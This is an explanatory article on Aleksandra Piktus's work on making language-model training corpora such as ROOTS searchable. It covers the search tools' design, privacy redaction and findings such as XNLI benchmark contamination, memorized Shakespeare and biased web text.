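# Aleksandra Piktus on open and searchable training data for language models

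## Who is Aleksandra Piktus, and what does she argue about training data?

Aleksandra Piktus is a research engineer who has worked on search and language models at Facebook, Hugging Face and Cohere. In 2022 and 2023, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets, she led the development of search engines for the text used to train large language models. She and her co-authors argued that people should be able to inspect that text and that doing so should be a normal step in making a model.

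A large language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text, given the beginning. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write the probability of a whole text as the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model gives real text a high probability. The pretraining data is the very large body of text used in the first stage of training. A corpus is any collection of texts gathered for study or training.

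### BigScience, BLOOM and ROOTS

Piktus's argument grew out of BigScience, an unusually open one-year research workshop that began in May 2021. It formed around Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers, and had a grant of time on Jean Zay, a public French supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and Le Scao and colleagues report that hundreds contributed directly. Linguists, philosophers and lawyers took part alongside the programmers. In July 2022 the workshop released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that handles 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) described it as the first multilingual model of its kind "trained in complete transparency".

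The workshop assembled ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes of text in 498 datasets, to train BLOOM. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, report that 62% of the text came from sources that participants chose and documented, some of them at events with regional groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a pre-processed crawl of the web, which native speakers helped to filter. The team included the crawl partly because earlier models had relied heavily on such text, and leaving it out might have undermined comparisons with them. They also document mistakes, such as a pipeline bug that restricted the GitHub code in the corpus to files under the GPL family of open-source licences.

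Piktus's part was the search engine, which lets people look up passages of ROOTS in a web browser. The corpus paper does not list her as an author, and she is not in the long contributor lists for BLOOM.

### From Facebook search to training data

Piktus came to training data from search. She started as a software engineer at Facebook, where she worked on search and on reducing the spread of misinformation, according to *Aleksandra Piktus*, a Sapienza University profile from the second year of her doctorate in Rome. She then moved to the Facebook AI Research lab in London and later to Hugging Face. By the time of the profile, she was a research engineer at Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. Her interests there included retrieval augmentation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and exploring pretraining data.

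Piktus (2026) combines those two interests in her doctoral thesis, *Unstructured data for large language models*, where a large body of web text can be something a model consults or something it learns from. The thesis abstract is one of the few places where she writes alone. In it she presents tools for qualitative analysis, which means reading passages of a corpus rather than computing statistics about it, as a way of making pretraining data more robust. In other papers, she and her co-authors add consent and accountability to this engineering reason.

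Piktus's public case rests on a few papers and one launch announcement, which leave little room for answering objections. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) set out the argument in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, in a two-paragraph introduction and a few pages of background. Piktus, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) return to it in *GAIA Search*, which describes a second search engine covering ROOTS and three other well-known datasets. Both are demonstration papers, a short format for presenting working software, and both had poster sessions on 11 July 2023 at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Toronto. Anna Rogers, a co-author of the ROOTS paper, gave a talk on similar lines that June, linking the need for transparent sourcing to the commercial spread of systems such as ChatGPT (Rogers, 2023).

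### The argument in the 2023 ROOTS paper

Larger models need more text, and in practice it comes mostly from the web. Dataset builders seldom crawl the web themselves. They usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and then use rules to clean it, as Piktus and her co-authors explain in the GAIA paper. They remove duplicates, pages that contain blacklisted words, and pages that a small language model rates as improbable prose. Machine-generated text still gets through, as do private details, copyrighted material and passages with the wrong language label.

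ROOTS holds about 598 million documents, which the search engine splits into some 2.2 billion passages of up to 128 words. A person who read one passage every thirty seconds, without sleep, would need about two thousand years to finish, so almost certainly nobody has read the whole corpus. Piktus and colleagues more cautiously express doubt about "the feasibility of curating and inspecting" data on this scale.

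A developer who doesn't know what is in the training text can't predict whom the model will serve badly, because a model will probably do best with the kinds of language it has seen most. Piktus and colleagues take an example from earlier critics of large models. OpenAI chose the web pages for its model GPT-2 by whether people had shared them on Reddit, a discussion site whose US users were 67% men and 64% aged 18 to 29. ROOTS is also unbalanced, despite the effort that went into it, with about 204 gigabytes of French and about 0.4 gigabytes for all the languages of the African region together.

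Consent is another concern. The best-known case is BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train Google's model BERT. Its compilers gathered the books without the authors' permission and eventually took the collection down. An author who cannot inspect a corpus cannot find out that it contains their book, let alone ask for its removal.

Test scores also become hard to interpret. If the pretraining data already contained the questions from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Developers can try to remove known tests before training, but they can only remove those they think of in advance, and outside evaluators may want to use others. The paper's last concern is that models sometimes store passages of their training text and repeat them word for word, which researchers call memorization. To tell a copied sentence from a new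 one, someone needs the original text to compare it with.

These four points make a good case for access to the text but a weaker one for reading it. A program can search a whole corpus for a test question, or for a suspicious sentence in a model's output, without anyone reading the rest. A table of file sizes shows the imbalance between French and the African languages. Permission depends on where a text came from, which the text itself may not indicate.

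Piktus and colleagues welcome new work on describing large datasets statistically, but they complain that easy tools for reading the data were mostly missing. A count gives the frequency of an offensive word, for example, but somebody has to read the passages to learn whether they are abuse, film dialogue or a study of abuse. A filter that treats them all alike will remove the wrong things. Reading also turns up problems that no one had thought to count. Once a reader notices something odd in a handful of passages, a program can measure how common it is.

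From this the authors draw their main recommendation, that qualitative analysis of training data should become "an essential step in the development of LLMs". Their first search engine came too late to meet that standard, since BLOOM had already been released when they presented it. Piktus and colleagues concede this in the GAIA paper, where they write that many of the ethical problems with such tools seem to arise because the tool arrives only after the dataset exists and models have been trained on it. They would prefer to build the tools for exploring a dataset before releasing it, so that its makers can find and fix the core problems first. This demands more of developers than public access after release, because it adds work before a release they may be in a hurry to make.

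### Opportunistic samples

The recommendation rests on a view about what a corpus is. Linguists had been assembling large text collections for decades before language models needed them, using different methods. The British National Corpus contains 100 million words and aims to represent the spoken and written British English of the late twentieth century. Experts picked each text by hand and obtained the copyright exemptions. Scholars built similar national corpora for other languages, including Japanese, and often added notes on grammar, meaning, genre and source. People who use these corpora know what kind of language the texts were chosen to represent.

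Web corpora, by contrast, are what Piktus and colleagues call "opportunistic samples of publicly available text". Their makers collected what was available without deciding in advance which speakers or subjects to represent, so there is often no record of such decisions. Piktus and colleagues trace problems with private data, faulty language labels and social bias to this way of collecting text. They also connect these problems to a habit in the field of giving work on data lower priority than work on models.

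They propose a substitute for hand-picking: if no one can vouch for each text on the way in, people should at least be able to examine the collection afterwards. Hand-picking would be impractical at this scale. The English part of ROOTS alone comes to about 470 gigabytes, which at six characters to a word is several hundred times the length of the British National Corpus. Corpus linguists had good methods for examining collections, such as the concordance, a list of every occurrence of a word with its surrounding words, but they lacked tools that could handle web-scale text. Specialists in information retrieval, the science behind search engines, had such tools but had shown little interest in using them on training data. The ROOTS search engine applies information retrieval tools to the linguists' problem of examining text at that scale.

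ROOTS falls between the two kinds of corpus. Participants selected and documented most of it, far more than is usual for a web corpus. But Laurençon and colleagues say that the choice of languages depended chiefly on which communities took part, because the project wanted people with expertise in each language.

### Inspection without programming

Piktus announced the tool on Twitter with a question, quoted in The Decoder's *Dataset search engine aims to increase transparency of language models*: "Why do LMs say what they say?" She added that often we don't know, but "now we might get a better idea". She was right to say "might", because a search engine can show that a model could have learned something from a passage in the corpus, but not whether it did.

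The same article gives her reason for wanting a tool that requires no programming. People need to be able to browse training material without that skill, she held, if they are to reach a shared understanding of the common problems and raise the bar for the next generation of models. (The article gives the searchable database "176 billion parameters". That is the size of BLOOM; the database is 1.6 terabytes of text.)

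The GAIA paper notes that researchers usually explore data in notebooks of Python code, which exclude anyone who cannot program and are too cumbersome for very large datasets. A search engine is expensive to set up, but its users then only need to type a query. The people with most at stake in a corpus are often people its builders never met. The Decoder mentions a woman who used a similar search engine, for the images in AI training sets, and found private medical photographs of herself. A developer's own statistics would probably not have revealed this, since only she was likely to recognise the pictures.

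### How much text a model needs

The first premise of the argument is that language models need ever more text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which Piktus also co-wrote, covers what developers can do when they run short. Under the scaling rules of the time, a model with 530 billion parameters needed 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text, nearly twenty times the size of ROOTS. Most languages have several orders of magnitude less text available than that.

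The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. The team trained about 400 models, with up to around 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens, and released the models and datasets. They judged each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text held back from training. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

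To describe how repetition wears out, they fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. With four passes, R is 3 and D′ is about 3.7 times U, so the repeats count for almost as much as new text. With sixteen passes, D′ is only about 10.5 times U. D′ can never exceed sixteen times U, however long training continues.

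Piktus herself helped with the writing and created the filtered datasets for a further experiment. One dataset kept only the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Models trained on this smaller set, over nearly two passes, did better on a range of language tasks. Removing duplicates did not bring this improvement, although Muennighoff and colleagues note that it may have benefits their tests did not capture, such as less memorization.

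Muennighoff and colleagues present their findings as a way to keep scaling models with the data at hand. The findings may also support the case for inspection, though that is an inference. If a quarter of the text, used four times, trains a model almost as well as the whole, a developer could be more selective and might settle for a smaller corpus that people have examined more closely. Reading all 44 billion tokens would take roughly 250 years without a break, so anyone who wanted to know what was in them would still need a search engine.

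## How can a training corpus be opened to search without being given away?

BigScience did not put all of ROOTS online for anyone to download. It had made agreements with organisations that supplied some of the text, and parts of the corpus contain personal details. The ROOTS Search Tool was a compromise that let anyone search the corpus and read short passages, but people who wanted whole documents had to apply for access.

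### Cutting and labelling the text

The makers first cut the documents into the 2.2 billion or so snippets of at most 128 words. Documents in ROOTS vary greatly in length, and the longest runs to 282,571 words, enough for more than 2,200 snippets. Without this step, the search engine would have to compare whole books with two-line forum posts. (The ROOTS paper's total of 598 million documents is probably too high. The figures that Piktus and colleagues give for the separate languages add up to only 509 million, and the difference is exactly the number of Chinese documents, which the printed total seems to count twice.)

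Each search result has an identifier that leads back to its source. It begins with the dataset's name and the document's number, followed by a question mark. For a fuzzy search, the rest records how the document was split and the snippet's place in the sequence, as in *dataset/document?seg=method&seg_id=7*. For an exact search, the rest is a single number indicating which occurrence of the query in the document the user is viewing. The tool links to the original web page only for sites that BigScience deliberately gathered from web crawls, because the other datasets did not record addresses consistently.

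### Fuzzy search

By default the tool runs a fuzzy search, which ranks snippets by how well their words match the query. Piktus and her co-authors built it with Pyserini, a toolkit for search research. It uses an index that lists the snippets containing each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. The engine looks up only the words in the query.

ROOTS needed 13 of these indexes. Ten cover single languages, two cover the Indic and Niger-Congo language groups, and one covers all the programming languages. Together the indexes take up more room than the text. The paper gives their total size as about 2.5 terabytes, though the sizes it lists for the separate indexes add up to about 3.3.

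The ranking comes from BM25, a standard formula in information retrieval. It gives each snippet a score by adding up one term for every word in the query:

score = Σ IDF · f / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/A))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the snippet, L is the snippet's length in words, and A is the average snippet length. IDF measures how rare the word is, using N, the number of snippets in the index, and n, the number that contain the word. The settings k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. Some versions of the formula also multiply every score by the same constant, which doesn't change the order.

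Suppose an invented collection has three snippets with an average length of six words. The query is "river flood", and k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, which are Pyserini's default settings. "River" occurs in all three snippets, so its IDF is only 0.134, while "flood" occurs in one and has an IDF of 0.981.

| Snippet | Words | "river" | "flood" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the river flood closed the road | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.587 |
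| B: the river met the river near another river | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.100 |
| C: the river was low | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.075 |

Snippet A is of average length, so each word contributes its IDF times 1/(1 + 0.9), and the score is (0.134 + 0.981) × 0.526. Snippet A scores by far the highest because it alone contains the rarer word. Snippet B mentions the river three times but scores only a third more than C, which mentions it once, because each repetition adds less than the one before and B's length slightly lowers its score.

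In the real English index, with 695 million snippets, rarity matters far more. A word that occurs in 1,000 of them has an IDF of about 13.5, while one that occurs in half of them has an IDF of about 0.7.

Search quality also depends on how the software recognises words. For major languages such as English, Pyserini has an analyser, a set of rules that may strip word endings and drop very common words. Catalan text goes through the Spanish analyser. For Vietnamese, Basque, the two language groups and computer code, the tool splits the text at spaces, so a word followed by a comma counts as a different word. In the GAIA paper, Piktus and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives worse results. Basque and the Niger-Congo languages, which have the least text in ROOTS, therefore also have some of the crudest search.

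### Exact search

If the user puts the query in double quotes, the tool returns only passages that contain it exactly, including capitals and punctuation. The makers built a suffix array for these searches over the whole corpus, without dividing it by language. They reused code that Google researchers had published for finding duplicates in training data.

A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. The word "cocoa" has five of them, and in alphabetical order they are:

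| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
| 2 | coa | 3 |
| 3 | cocoa | 1 |
| 4 | oa | 4 |
| 5 | ocoa | 2 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 3, 1, 4, 2. The computer doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, since it can read them from the text. All suffixes beginning with "co" are next to each other in the sorted list, so the computer only needs to find the first and last of them. To find the first, it compares "co" with the suffix in the middle row to determine which half contains the match, and repeats this within that half until it reaches row 2. It finds the last match, row 3, in the same way. The matches start at letters 3 and 1, and the computer can count them from the row numbers without visiting each one: 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

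Doubling the text adds one step to each of these searches. In a text of 1.6 trillion characters, finding the first match takes about 41 steps, and finding the last takes about 41 more. The tool shows the number of matches at the top of the page and lists them in random order. It builds each snippet at search time from the words on either side of the match, so it can't miss a phrase because the phrase was split between two snippets.

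A plain suffix array needs a lot of storage because it holds a position for every character. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed alternative, the FM-index, which biologists often use to search DNA. It is 0.44 times the size of the text and 7% of the size of a standard suffix array. At those ratios, ROOTS would need about 0.7 terabytes instead of about 10.

### Personal data

BigScience knew that OSCAR, the web-crawled part of ROOTS, contained a lot of personal information. Before training BLOOM, the team ran a script over OSCAR to remove text that matched patterns such as the form of an email address. But they did not overwrite the stored dataset, so it still held the original details, and a search engine that displayed it unchanged would have published them.

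Piktus and her co-authors therefore ran an improved version of the script on every result before showing it to the user. They left the removals visible so that users could see the extent of the problem without seeing the personal information. A search for "gmail.com", for example, returned passages with labels in place of the addresses. The code for a sister copy of the tool on Hugging Face used labels such as "REDACTED EMAIL", in bright green on pink.

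The script removes only text that matches its patterns, and it has no pattern for ordinary names. The authors suggest that people search for their own names to find out whether and how they appear in the corpus. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) did so and got "an interesting insight into what it knows about me".

The tool also lets people search for each other. Piktus and colleagues acknowledge that it might display sensitive or harmful text, and that it could help malicious users gather information on a topic from many sources, which is harder to do with the raw files. To limit these risks, they redact personal data, show only snippets and require people to sign up before reading whole documents. These measures limit how much a stranger can read at once, but they do less to stop someone from gathering scattered facts, since a search engine brings together passages from many sources.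 Because the tool redacts the results but not the index, someone who already had a person's email address could probably search for it and read the text around it.

### Snippets and full access

The snippets were also meant to protect the corpus as a whole, and Piktus and colleagues write that they leave "no practical way to reconstruct the full corpus". This is a fair claim about the whole of ROOTS. The sister copy's settings allow at most 100 results per page, so copying the corpus would mean loading about 22 million pages, even if no snippet ever appeared twice. A single document is less well protected, because someone could keep searching for the last few words of each snippet in quotes and read a little further each time.

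Auditors face the same obstacle, because a passage of 128 words may not show whether an insult comes from a novel, a court record or a web forum. The authors call this restriction a major limitation. Links to the original pages help where they exist, and an auditor can search for phrases from different parts of a document to check whether all of it is in the corpus. Researchers could also apply to join the BigScience Data group on Hugging Face, whose members had access to the full datasets.

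### Removal requests

A button beside each result let users flag it. In the sister copy, the button opened an online form where users could explain why they thought a passage infringed someone's privacy or intellectual property. They didn't need a BigScience account to find the passage.

However, nobody promised to act on the reports. Piktus and colleagues say they collected the reports mainly for future research on how to govern data collaboratively. The body that might have handled removal requests existed only during the workshop. They add that a later project with the same data hosts and agreements could use the reports to honour the requests.

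A writer who used the search tool to find her work in ROOTS could prove that it was there and complain, but she had no one to remove it. Removing it would not have changed BLOOM anyway, because training had finished.

### GAIA Search and Spacerini

GAIA Search applied the same approach to three more datasets. C4 is a filtered web crawl that Google researchers used to train the model T5. The Pile is a collection of English text from many sources, and developers often use it to train openly released models. LAION-2B-en consists of image captions from the web with links to the pictures. LAION data was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

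| Dataset | Text | Snippets | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 829 GB | 1.59 billion | 1.3 TB |
| The Pile | 825 GB | 0.67 billion | 1.2 TB |
| ROOTS | 1.6 TB | 2.17 billion | 2.6 TB |
| LAION captions | 503 GB | 1.35 billion | 446 GB |

GAIA covers 5.8 billion snippets with 5.55 terabytes of indexes. It allows snippets of up to 256 words, though the number of ROOTS snippets is unchanged, so those probably kept the old limit. For LAION, GAIA merges identical captions and lists all the matching image links under each one. It uses only BM25, without a suffix array, so it cannot confirm that a sentence occurs word for word.

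The makers also wanted others to build such tools, and *Spacerini* (Akiki, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), with Piktus as third author, presents a kit for this. A short program loads a collection of texts, divides it into pieces and indexes them with Pyserini. It then creates a search page from a template and publishes the page on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts small web applications. Data too large for the user's disk can be streamed from elsewhere during indexing. The team built 13 search engines this way, including ones for Arabic, Bengali and Swahili text, and suggested the kit for librarians, journalists and students as well as AI researchers.

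Spacerini can also keep the texts and the index private and give the public only the search page. This made the ROOTS compromise available to any dataset owner. But in 2023 the free hosting included only 50 gigabytes of disk space. Only four of the 13 ROOTS indexes (Indonesian, Catalan, Basque and Niger-Congo) would have fitted, and the English one took 766 gigabytes. Akiki and colleagues suggest searching the parts of a large corpus separately, paying for more space or applying to Hugging Face for a grant.

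### Searching before release

The GAIA paper mainly proposes having such tools ready before a dataset is released, which would help most with the problems that are hardest to undo. For example, deleting a private address from the original dataset doesn't remove it from copies other people have already downloaded. A team searching its own data before release also doesn't need redaction or snippet limits, since it already has the text.

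Others have since made similar proposals. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a guide for developers, recommends searching and analysing training data and lists the ROOTS tool as one way to do so. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text index of 8.6 trillion tokens of training data and expresses the hope that analysing the full training data will become part of the standards for releasing a model.

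Someone has to keep the service running after its release. In the GAIA paper, Piktus and colleagues warn that the cost and complexity of hosting an index fall on the tool's maker, which is manageable for small datasets but harder for terabytes of text. They were looking for a partial solution at the time. More powerful search still takes more storage. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which also finds similarly worded passages, needs 21.6 terabytes to cover 1.4 trillion tokens, including the text itself. An older index that finds only exact matches takes 9.9 terabytes for the same collection, excluding the text. The larger index took 54 hours to build, but a public service has to store it for as long as people want to search.

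### What became of the tools

The ROOTS tool broke down at least once early on. In *Tool giving 500 errors*, the user alex-gptzero reported that every query failed and that hosting a copy would be too costly. The BigScience Data team replied that the server should be back that day.

A later interruption lasted longer. By 25 November 2024, the tool's page on Hugging Face was labelled "Paused", and a user had asked in its discussion section, "Is this tool down for good?" A copy of the page from December 2025 shows an error message in place of the search box. According to the log, the program failed at startup when its request for a list of BigScience's datasets returned "Unauthorized". It is not clear from the log why nobody had fixed this. In May 2026 the page still showed a runtime error, and its code had not changed for about three years. A duplicate that the BigCode project had made to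 search computer code was also failing on Hugging Face in June 2024.

GAIA's last known state is better but less certain. Hugging Face labeled its page "Sleeping" in January 2025 and "Running" that March. The label applies to the web page, and the indexes are on separate machines, so "Running" does not prove that searches worked.

The makers of both tools published their code, so others could in principle run them again. Anyone can download and index the text of C4, so the main obstacle there is money. A new host for the ROOTS tool would first need access to the full corpus, which most of the people Piktus and her co-authors built it for never had.

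## What did searching the data reveal?

The most important finding made with the ROOTS tool while it was working concerned XNLI, a standard test of language understanding. Each question gives two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The test covers 15 languages, so researchers often use it to compare multilingual models. According to Piktus and colleagues, a search of ROOTS had shown that BLOOM "should not be evaluated on XNLI" because its training text contained test data.

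### Benchmark contamination

Leaked test questions can put a worse model ahead of a better one. Suppose a model would get 60% of unfamiliar questions right, but its training data contained a fifth of the test, with answers. If it memorized all of those answers, it would score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, ahead of a model that scored 65% with none of the test in its training data.

In an experiment described in Slator's *Overestimation in AI Translation Evaluation*, researchers from Google and Boston University planted test examples in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Even small amounts of contamination made the models look significantly better at translation than they were.

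OpenAI tried to remove its chosen tests from GPT-3's data before training, but this doesn't help with tests that outsiders choose later. With a tool for searching the training data, an outside researcher can at least look up a sample of a test's questions before using the test.

A search of ROOTS turned up data from XNLI, a finding that Piktus and colleagues credit to a post by the Twitter user WilliamBarrHeld. The post's ID number, which encodes the time, dates it to 28 October 2022, about three months after BLOOM's release. The paper mentions the finding in a single sentence and doesn't report how much of XNLI was in ROOTS, in which languages, or whether the answers were included.

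It is also unclear how the XNLI test got into ROOTS. The web crawl is a plausible route. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) lists XNLI test or development data in four other corpora made up largely of web text. One is a 2023 release of OSCAR, and an earlier OSCAR release supplied 38% of ROOTS.

Le Scao and colleagues report that BLOOM scored about 33% on XNLI, no better than guessing, so there is no sign in its scores that it had memorized the answers. The leak matters more for BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM with extra training on many kinds of task. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) left XNLI out of that extra training so they could use it to test whether the model had learned to handle new tasks. BLOOMZ scored 53%, but it may have already been trained on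 some of the questions as part of ROOTS.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that the leak explains little of this improvement. The team gave the same extra training to mT5, a Google model with a different pretraining corpus, and the resulting model scored 48%. The remaining five-point gap could come from the leak, BLOOMZ's much larger size or something else. The mT5 corpus may also have contained XNLI, since it is a multilingual relative of C4, which is on the list from Sainz and colleagues. This uncertainty is reason enough to use a different test.

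Researchers kept testing BLOOM on XNLI anyway. Two months later, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) used XNLI in *BLOOM+1* to measure how well BLOOM could learn six new languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) used it to track how BLOOM's abilities carry over from English to other languages.

### Languages missing from the list

Piktus and her co-authors also found Danish and Ukrainian passages in ROOTS, though neither language is among its 46 listed ones. The passages came from OSCAR, academic papers and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

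Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues estimated from a 1% sample of ROOTS that 0.54% of the text was Japanese, 0.21% German and 0.006% Thai. ROOTS lists none of these languages. The Thai share corresponds to about 20 million tokens, and the same calculation gives about 700 million for German. A contributor to *BLOOM training languages inconsistencies*, a discussion on BLOOM's Hugging Face page, calculated that Chi Tumbuka, an officially listed language, had only about 68,000.

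Such details can undermine an experiment. *Understanding BLOOM* (2022) tested small versions of BLOOM on the German part of XNLI, assuming that the training data contained no German. The best scored 38%, so the hidden German can't have helped much. The problem is more serious when a model does well in a language supposedly absent from its training data. In *Language Contamination Helps Explains the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer found that supposedly English corpora often contain hundreds of millions of non-English tokens, which helps explain why English models do surprisingly well in other languages.

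BLOOMZ likewise did better than chance on XNLI in Thai. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned skills that don't depend on the language. But if the XNLI data that leaked into ROOTS included the Thai version, BLOOMZ may have already seen the Thai questions.

### Hamlet, Macbeth and memorization

Piktus and colleagues used Shakespeare to examine memorization. When they gave BLOOM the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, it continued the speech correctly, both when it always chose the most probable next token and when it chose at random among the most probable ones. The search tool found at least 47 sources for the speech in ROOTS.

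They then tried a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, in which Lady Macduff complains that in this world doing harm is often praised and doing good can be dangerous folly. ROOTS had at least 7 sources for it, but BLOOM got it wrong. Its version equated doing harm with doing good and ended "to do good is to do harm".

This fits earlier research, which found that models are more likely to memorize text that occurs many times in their training data. But two quotations are too few to show how many copies a model needs to memorize a text, and these two differ in other ways, such as how often people quote parts of them. The counts are also minimums, since an exact search for "To be or not to be" would miss every edition that prints a comma after the first "be".

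An exact search showed that the new ending of BLOOM's made-up *Macbeth* line was not in ROOTS, so BLOOM had not copied it word for word. A fuzzy search found dozens of passages where "good" and "harm" appear close together, especially in the phrase "do more harm than good". Piktus and colleagues call these the likely indirect sources. That is reasonable, but BLOOM could also have produced the ending by reversing the first half of its own line.

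### True, false and invented facts

A search can show whether a model had any chance of learning a fact. Piktus and her co-authors found 231 references in ROOTS to the death of Queen Elizabeth, all about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. This was predictable, since BLOOM came out in July 2022 and Elizabeth II died that September. It is still one of the paper's best examples of why someone should read the passages, because a count alone would have given the impression that BLOOM had plenty of information about the recent death.

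The abbreviation "LLM" presents a similar problem. It means "large language model" in the academic papers in ROOTS, but in OSCAR it mostly stands for Legum Magister, a law degree, or "limited liability company".

Another search turned up at least five snippets from OSCAR claiming that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. The paper doesn't compare this with the number of passages that give his birthplace correctly, or report whether BLOOM repeated the claim. Five snippets out of 2.2 billion might have no effect on a model, but they show that false claims got past the filters. Piktus and colleagues argue that developers can only keep improving filters by looking at the data.

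The team could look for this falsehood because it was already famous. A false rumour about a less prominent person could stay in the same web crawl for years because nobody had a reason to search for it. The Decoder reports a less expected discovery, that some of the racial slurs and hate speech in ROOTS came from film subtitles. In another case, the team searched for phrases from different parts of a news article and found that its opening paragraphs were missing from ROOTS.

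A search that finds nothing can also be informative. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a nonsense question about when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. BLOOM answered that the first time was in the late 19th century, when the bridge went from San Francisco to Cairo, although the bridge only opened in 1937. The team found no such story in ROOTS, and no mention of anything else travelling from San Francisco to Cairo.

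So BLOOM probably made up the journey. However, the evidence for this is weaker than for the 231 references to the queen, because a search can only rule out the wordings someone has tried. ROOTS might contain a joke about moving bridges, or a story in another language, that these searches missed.

### "Two Muslims"

Earlier research had found that GPT-3 continued the words "Two Muslims walked into" with violence 66% of the time. Piktus and colleagues collected ten continuations from BLOOM, and four mentioned guns or death. Ten samples are too few to tell whether BLOOM is less biased. A standard 95% confidence interval for four out of ten runs from about 12% to 74%, so BLOOM's true rate could be as high as GPT-3's.

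When the team searched ROOTS for the exact phrase, they found research papers about this bias. A search for just "Two Muslims" returned many passages from OSCAR that mention violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied. This suggests that BLOOM may have learned the association from the web crawl. But the paper doesn't count these passages or compare them with results for a phrase such as "Two Christians".

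### From a match to a cause

Even a full count of the violent passages would not prove that they caused BLOOM's violent continuations. To test that, researchers could remove the passages, retrain the model and see whether its output changes. Retraining a model as large as BLOOM would be extremely expensive, but the test is practical for smaller models.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) similarly searched training data for text from benchmarks. The researchers had found a way of selecting training text that improved test scores, and they wanted to rule out contamination, meaning test questions that had leaked into the training data. They deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test item, which removed only 0.13% of the 630 million documents. They then repeated the selection and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. The improvement remained,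 so contamination could not explain it.

The study also shows that matches can mislead. Three of the tests, BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, overlapped most with a corpus of educational web pages, but the shared passages did not include the answers.

Other research tries to estimate which training examples caused an output. *TRAK* (2023) presents one such method and tests it on a benchmark in which researchers train a model further on a set of short texts and note which questions it can answer only afterwards. The method then has to identify the texts responsible. A search engine has no such before-and-after comparison and can only find texts that look relevant.

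### Tracing a model's output automatically

Users of the ROOTS tool had to choose which phrase in a model's output to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that automates this step. The tool finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in trillions of tokens of training text, retrieves documents containing them and ranks the documents with BM25. It builds on infini-gram, an index that uses a suffix array, as the ROOTS tool did for exact search.

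*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to the moral judgements of OLMo-2-32B, a model from the same institute. Little of the model's writing matched its training data word for word. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The researchers take this as a sign that the model did not copy its judgements. But the decision is probably the shortest part of an answer, so it would contain few of the matching tokens anyway.

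OLMoTrace also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and functions. Each tool was scored on how high it ranked the true source, with 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and the scores were averaged. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 percentage points. Each new name breaks up a match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many unrelated files.

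### How common is contamination?

Infini-gram mini uses its compressed index to measure contamination in open corpora and recent web crawls. Its *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes the share of each test's entries that it classes as contaminated. The last three columns here are Common Crawl snapshots from 2025, labelled by week.

| Test | The Pile | DCLM | Week 18 | Week 21 | Week 26 |
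|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2% | 28.4% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates vary a lot between snapshots. For GSM8K, the rate rose from under 1% to almost 75%, then fell to 7%. A few pages that reproduce most of the test would be enough to cause such a jump. A developer who trained on the week 21 snapshot could therefore have a serious problem that one who used week 18 avoided, and neither would know without checking.

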